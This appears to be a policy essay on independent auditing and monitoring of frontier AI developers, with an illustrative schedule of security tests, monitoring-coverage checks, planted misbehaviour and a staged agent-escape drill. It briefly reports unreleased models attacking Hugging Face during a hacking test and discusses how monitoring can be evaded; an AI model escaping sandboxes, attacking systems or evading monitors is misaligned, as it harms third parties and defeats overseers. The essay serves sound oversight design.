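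Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that employee-level access means having as much to read as an employee, and that a team of six that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

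The Hugging Face inquiry supports him. Three outside researchers spent two days at OpenAI and were then invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones reported that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team may need AI tools to read everything, but somebody then has to check a sample of the tools' work. An evaluator who uses the developer's own models is also relying partly on the thing under review.

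A few people can still do good work if they choose what to examine, as Cleveland's police monitors did by reading a sample of cases. But police records come in comparable units, and it's much harder to randomly sample the ways an AI system might go wrong.

Evaluators also have to protect what they learn, and the more they learn, the more they have to spend on security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got nothing sensitive. The incidents were minor, but they help explain why AI companies hesitate to let evaluators take confidential information off company premises.

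### Audits that laws require

In Illinois, SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of AI developers from 2028. If the auditors compare what a developer did with what its safety framework promised, they will come closer to monitoring than the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do now. A developer also can't cancel an audit that the law requires. But an auditor who came every January would not have found out about July's attack on Hugging Face until about six months after it happened. Yearly audits suit policies, records and staffing, but someone also needs to be there while a test is running.

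California's two laws of 2026 deal with who checks AI developers. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns independent verification. A registry makes it easier to see who the auditors are, and it could help a developer or regulator avoid one with a bad record. But it doesn't require any audits, so developers will hire auditors only if another law makes them or they choose to.

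The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or a loss of control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

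A code of practice sets out one way to comply with the act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements another way. Developers that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. After release, they must also give outside evaluators free access to the model so that the checking can continue.

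The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, that is:

€40 billion × 0.03 = €1.2 billion

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so Europe's fines are much more likely to outweigh what a developer could gain by skipping a check. But the commission would fine a developer for breaking the act rather than the code, so a developer that ignored the code but controlled its risks properly in some other way would have a defence.

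The code allows two exceptions to outside testing before release. A developer can skip the testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip it after searching early enough for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finding none. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

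The second exception resembles a force majeure clause, and it may apply quite often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers that would benefit from the exception, says few outside organisations can rigorously assess the most advanced models. A developer could also worsen the shortage by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept, so the commission would need to examine the terms as well as how long the developer searched.

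## A monitored schedule for an AI developer

Researchers and the industry have published designs for outside review of AI developers, and a monitored schedule could borrow from several of them.

### The published designs

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the design closest to monitoring. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Judging whether the framework is any good requires a different review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

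Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions and let a developer mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures, reports and staff interviews | Also staff messages, system logs and tests of models |
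| Test | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific checks | A long list of specific checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer falls short | Nothing has to wait | Some steps wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some steps wait until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

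They think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in a first review. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. A developer could have accountants who know little about advanced AI read its board minutes, then announce the review without disclosing the result.

The lists of specific checks are more useful, because many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. To test a developer's promise to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model, Homewood and colleagues would have the reviewer check, for example, whether two named employees are in charge of watching for changes and whether the team goes over the safety case after each release. But a developer could pass all of these yes-or-no checks and still have a safety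 case that is wrong, much as Facebook passed its early privacy assessments.

Even in the comprehensive version, the developer controls the consequences. It decides beforehand which steps would have to wait and which areas count as key, and it can choose to act only on the findings it agrees with. This is weaker than a hold point, where an outsider decides whether the developer has passed.

#### Levels of assurance

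The proposal from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is broader. Their auditors would verify a developer's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They sort audits into four levels, according to how much confidence the results deserve:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | When it might be possible | Rough cost |
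|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff do | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
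| 4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The costs are also very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

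A monitor would need at least level 2. At level 1, auditors largely take the developer's word for how it works. At level 2, they can interview staff, read records of decisions, and confirm that the developer followed its own rules before releasing a model. But they can't find a training run that the developer hides, which weakens any promise about what must happen before training starts.

Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers bought more audits. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but it matters less for the list of what each level could miss, because that list doesn't make auditors look good.

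#### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments gives outsiders a smaller role. They can confirm the developer's own tests, run different ones, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report does not cover auditing in general or compliance with regulations. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and give them only the information necessary.

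Limiting what an outsider sees is good security practice. But under this approach, which suits the Forum's member developers, the developer usually sets the question, and an assessor who gets only enough information to answer it can't easily find out whether it was the right one.

The report is more helpful on how to read a safety case. Reviewers should look for places where a developer treats a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, leaves out contrary evidence, or underestimates attackers. The Forum also warns that documents describe how safeguards should work but show little about how they perform under stress.

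### A four-stage illustration

The developer, dates and pass marks in the illustrative schedule below are invented. The developer signs the agreement on 1 January 2027. It hopes to start a training run on 1 March 2028, using more than twice as much computation as it used to train its largest model so far.

| Stage | Due | Evidence | Checker | Report | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
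| Security standard | 30 June 2027 | Access logs, settings and a test theft | Security audit firm | 15 August 2027 | It pays a daily penalty, and the larger run waits |
| Internal monitoring | 30 September 2027 | A sample of AI agents' work, and planted misbehaviour | AI evaluation organisation | 31 October 2027 | It switches off any agents that the system doesn't cover |
| Incident drill | October 2027, on a day the checkers choose | Timed notes and system logs | Both of the above | 15 November 2027 | It stops all hacking tests until it passes a repeat |
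| Safety case | Before the larger run | The safety case, filed by 1 December 2027, and the three earlier reports | Panel of three reviewers | 30 January 2028 | The run can't start |

The developer pays into an account that an independent trustee controls, and the trustee chooses and pays the checkers. Gujarat's pollution audits became far more accurate under similar rules. Nobody who leads a check may own shares in the developer, a rule that Brundage and colleagues also recommend. The checkers publish their results on the report dates and put sensitive details in a confidential annex.

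#### The security standard

"Strong security" is too vague to be a milestone. In the illustration, the developer must make it impossible for any one employee to copy the weights of its best models, and must log every attempt to open the weights. After the due date, the audit firm hires hackers and gives them an ordinary employee's login. They have four weeks to try to steal a decoy file that the developer protects in the same way as the weights.

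Homewood and colleagues rate security audit firms highly for handling secrets and poorly for AI expertise. That suits this stage, because a thief can copy a file without understanding it. If the hackers fail, that shows only that one team couldn't get in within four weeks. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and money, so the agreement should state which kind of attacker the standard is meant to stop.

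#### Coverage of internal monitoring

The developer promises that its monitoring system covers at least 99 percent of the tasks its AI agents carry out inside the company, and every hacking test. The evaluation organisation picks 1,000 tasks at random from the records of computer use and checks whether the monitoring system recorded each of them. A sample from the monitoring system's own records would always get a perfect score, because those records list only the tasks the system detected.

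The developer passes if the system missed no more than 3 of the 1,000. A system that covered only 99 percent of tasks would pass by luck about 1 percent of the time. The hacking tests have a stricter rule because even a small gap in coverage is dangerous if it includes tests like those that led to the Hugging Face attack.

A system can also record everything without flagging bad behaviour. To test for this, the evaluators plant 50 harmless imitations of bad behaviour, such as an agent trying to reach a forbidden address, and the system must alert a person to at least 45 of them within an hour. The developer doesn't know in advance what the evaluators will plant, so it can't tune the system to catch those examples and little else.

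#### The drill

In October the checkers stage an escape on a day that only two of the developer's executives know about. Test agents appear to have left their sandbox and broken into another company's systems. Staff must notice within 30 minutes, shut down every affected agent within two hours, and contact the other company within 24 hours. The checkers tell the other company beforehand so that it doesn't call the police.

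OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework already promised "safety drills" to test how well the company would cope with an emergency, and *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted this with approval. Homewood and colleagues list rehearsals of incident response among the evidence that a reviewer could use. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026).

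Staff may not use a switch even when they have one, and OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the suspicious hacking test in June 2026. The drill should therefore begin with ambiguous signs rather than an obvious alarm, so that it tests how staff decide whether to interrupt expensive work before the danger is certain, as well as whether the machinery works.

#### The safety case

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for training a model is harder to make, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Still, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes training in the development that a safety case can cover.

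In the illustration, the developer uses smaller models to predict what the new one will be able to do, and explains how its security, monitoring and emergency procedures would contain those abilities. It also names the tests it will run at set points during training and the results that would make it stop. The panel can accept the case, reject it with reasons, or accept it with conditions, such as a smaller training run.

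The earlier stages make this case much easier to judge. If the developer claims it would catch a misbehaving agent, the panel can look up how many of the 50 planted examples it caught. Acceptance covers only the run and safeguards the case describes, so it lapses if the developer doubles the run or switches off part of its monitoring. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audit conclusions in general because AI systems change often.

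### When an outsider is late

The developer in the illustration depends on several outsiders, and any of them can be late. Whether the developer should get more time depends on how it would use that time.

#### A late supplier

Suppose the security standard requires new servers, which the supplier delivers 50 days late. The developer ordered them on time and reported the problem promptly, as a force majeure clause would normally require. Its plan had 15 days of float, so the due date moves by 35 days:

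50 − 15 = 35 days

The new date is 4 August 2027, and the developer owes nothing for the delay. The security firm's report also moves by 35 days, to 19 September. The panel doesn't need that report until 1 December, so the larger training run can still start on time.

The weights are easier to steal during those 35 days, whoever caused the delay. An extension should therefore come with a temporary safeguard, such as halving the number of employees who can open the files. The developer might object that this punishes it for someone else's mistake, but the restriction would be less harmful than a theft.

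#### A late evaluator

Suppose the panel hasn't decided on the safety case by 30 January, 60 days after it received a complete file, and the developer has done everything it promised. The training run still has to wait, because the safety case is a hold point and the run would be just as dangerous if the evaluator were at fault. If the safety case were an ordinary milestone, the fair response would be to give the developer more time and let it carry on with its other work, including the run.

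A developer that is eager to start will help the panel work fast, for instance by answering questions the same day and finding the right engineer for an interview.

The wait also gives the panel a lot of power. Suppose the new model would bring the developer $5.5 million a day. If the panel takes 30 days too long, the developer loses $165 million, while the panel might earn about $1 million for the whole job, based on the estimate for a level 2 audit. A panel could use that power to demand records that have little to do with the safety case. More probably, it would put off a decision it might later have to defend in public.

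The developer can use the same figures to pressure the reviewers, reminding them what each day of delay costs and hinting that they will never work in the industry again. Making the panel pay for the delay would be worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could face large claims.

#### Deadlines, substitutes and long-stop dates

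A review deadline helps only if the agreement states what follows when it passes. The table compares three rules for a panel that misses its deadline of 30 January:

| Rule | When the run can start | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as approval | 1 March, as planned | Nobody has finished checking |
| The developer waits for the same panel | Unknown | One panel can block the run indefinitely |
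| A substitute panel takes over and has 45 days | 15 March, if it accepts the case | The developer may try to get an easier reviewer |

The first rule also rewards a developer for sending a confusing file that takes more than 60 days to understand.

A substitute works only if it is ready. Google's search committee spent ten weeks negotiating its terms, longer than the whole 45 days. The trustee should therefore choose the substitute at the start, have it sign the confidentiality agreement, and send it each stage's report as it comes out. If this costs another $1 million, that equals less than five hours of lost income at $5.5 million a day. The trustee should also decide when the substitute takes over, so that the developer can't wear out a strict panel in the hope of a lenient one.

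As with any review period, the clock should pause while the panel waits for missing information. The panel should also publish its main questions and pass marks before it sees the file. Brundage and colleagues favour setting these in advance because this stops an evaluator from choosing the standard to fit the result. They also want auditors to be free to follow up surprises, so the panel should be able to add a question if it gives a written reason. An arbitrator can decide whether the new question justifies more time.

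A long-stop date needs particular care. If the developer could start the run when a long-stop date passed, it would only have to outlast its reviewers. In the illustration, the long-stop date of 30 April 2028 ends the reviewers' control over the decision instead. The arbitrator then has 14 days to accept the case, reject it or allow a smaller run, using whatever evidence exists. If the arbitrator is late as well, the run still waits. **The developer is entitled to a prompt decision, but a late decision never becomes a yes.**

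#### A late government tester

Only a government can run tests that require secret knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons. No private substitute could take over if the officials were busy with another developer or a new administration had lost interest in the work.

The panel could then assume that the test would have found the dangerous ability. If the developer already has safeguards strong enough for a model with that ability, the run can go ahead under them. If it doesn't, the run waits for the test or for better safeguards. This makes training more expensive, perhaps needlessly, but it stops a government from blocking the run by doing nothing.

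### Penalties and conditions

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day:

$40 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $110 million

A daily penalty of $5,000, the top rate in the earlier example of the late filter, would equal about four seconds of this revenue. California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, would equal about 13 minutes of it.

Comparing the penalties with the company's revenue of $110 million a day makes them look even smaller than they are, because the company gains only a fraction of that by skipping the stage. In the example of the late panel, it gained $5.5 million a day, or 5 percent of revenue. A penalty would have to exceed that gain to deter the developer, and would have to exceed $11 million a day if the developer saw only an even chance of having to pay.

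A flat penalty also becomes weaker as the company grows. Suppose the agreement sets a penalty of $6 million a day, and the developer's revenue doubles before the stage falls due. If the new model would still add 5 percent to revenue, it is now worth $11 million a day, and paying the penalty is cheaper than waiting. A penalty set as a percentage of recent revenue would grow with the company. The money shouldn't go to the evaluators, who would then profit from failing the developer.

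#### Making the next step wait

If the developer can't start its run until it passes, it loses the $5.5 million a day anyway. Nobody has to calculate or collect that money, and the loss grows with the company. So a condition on training or release is usually a better tool than a penalty for an AI developer's most important promises.

A condition on release alone wouldn't have applied to the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. A condition on training applies earlier, but a developer could avoid it by splitting the run. If the agreement covers any run more than twice the size of the largest so far, a developer could train one model in two runs, each one and a half times the size of the largest, and neither would be covered. The threshold must therefore apply to all the computation that went into a model, which in this example is three times the old maximum.

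It also has to rely on the developer to declare its runs, because level 2 audits can't find hidden ones. A run of this size takes many people, so a promise that staff may report an undeclared run directly to the trustee would help.

Blocking a training run is too severe a sanction for small failures. If it were the only one, a trustee would probably overlook a report two weeks late, and the developer would learn that deadlines don't matter. Homewood and colleagues expect that requiring a developer to comply in every area before it goes ahead would create the strongest incentive, but they note that this severely limits the developer's flexibility.

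The illustration therefore uses financial penalties where a delay is mostly a matter of cost. For the security standard, the penalty is 1 percent of daily revenue, or $1.1 million. That could be enough, because postponing security work saves the developer much less than postponing a model would cost it. The developer must also postpone the larger run, because a missed standard leaves a gap in the safety case.

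### Objections to using the model for AI

#### Half-yearly reports are too slow

Two members of Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have required audits of the leading developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A report on OpenAI that followed the 2026 timetable of Chicago's police monitor would have come out three months after the attack on Hugging Face and covered only the warning signs before the attack.

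A monitor should check different things at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. A new training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the systems that change from day to day. The four-stage schedule partly follows this approach, because each stage has its own report and the larger run can't start between reports.

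The weak point is the software for continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues place extensive continuous monitoring at level 3, a level they thought might be possible in early 2027 at the earliest. Until the software works, the developer should have to report any serious incident to the evaluators within a day.

#### There are too few experts

The few organisations that can do this work compete with the developers for staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

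Larger firms can supply more staff, but they may have other business with the developer. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

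Even an evaluator that only does evaluations has trouble staying independent with so few clients. In other fields, a common rule treats a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's income. An evaluator that worked equally for five AI developers would get 20 percent of its income from each. Paying evaluators from a common fund would solve this, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

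The schedule can also reserve experts for the work that needs them. Ordinary security specialists can do most of the first stage, and accountants could match records of computer use with monitoring logs. The panel for the safety case is the hardest part to staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to help with audits, which could add to the pool of candidates, though not quickly. If several developers wanted a review in the same month, some would have to wait.

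#### Secrets may leak

Outsiders do cause leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties responsible for 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A stolen description of how to train a better model could be worth billions, and the thief might use it with fewer precautions.

Most of the evidence in the first three stages isn't about how to build a model. An evaluator can count the tasks a monitoring system missed without learning how the developer trained the agents. For the safety case, the panel can work on the developer's computers in a secure room, with a log of every file it opens, and different reviewers can see different parts. Engineers have also tried software that lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such system, but only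 on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Strict secrecy rules can also discourage staff from talking to evaluators. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will be careful around evaluators. The agreement should therefore list what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and forbid the developer from punishing them for doing so.

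#### Rivals are not bound

A less careful rival may overtake a developer that waits for a safety panel, as Cummins feared when other engine makers asked for more time. This objection is much weaker for the first three stages, which require money and effort but let the developer keep training and selling models during them. An audit costing a few million dollars is a tiny expense for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

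The objection is serious for the larger training run. One reply is to let the developer ask for a faster review if a rival starts a similar run without any check. The trustee could then call in more reviewers, but the developer would still need the panel to accept its safety case. If the developer could skip the panel whenever a rival was close, the hold point would have the same gap as Anthropic's current policy on pausing.

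A law that covers every developer would be a better answer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies that train the most capable models to submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

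By 1 December Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances. But an American law wouldn't bind a rival that trains and sells its models entirely abroad.

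#### No court stands behind a voluntary promise

If the developer starts its run without the panel's approval, the trustee can announce it and do little else.

The developer could make the hold point harder to ignore by putting the schedule in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, which the attorney general can enforce. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and the company could move any of them into its enforceable framework at any time.

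That protection is limited because the developer can still rewrite its framework and the penalty is small. The developer could protect the schedule better by signing a contract that gives the trustee the right to ask a judge to stop the run. A judge might still hesitate to order this, but the developer would have to defend its decision in court. Large customers could also make the schedule a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this when they buy, particularly for health and defence.

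A settlement of California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be stronger if the two sides included a schedule like this one and asked the judge to adopt it as an order. OpenAI would then risk contempt if it started a training run that the order forbade. Unless lawmakers act, other developers could still make promises that nobody can enforce. Lau and colleagues reported that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power would cover only deployment, so dangerous training runs would need a separate rule.
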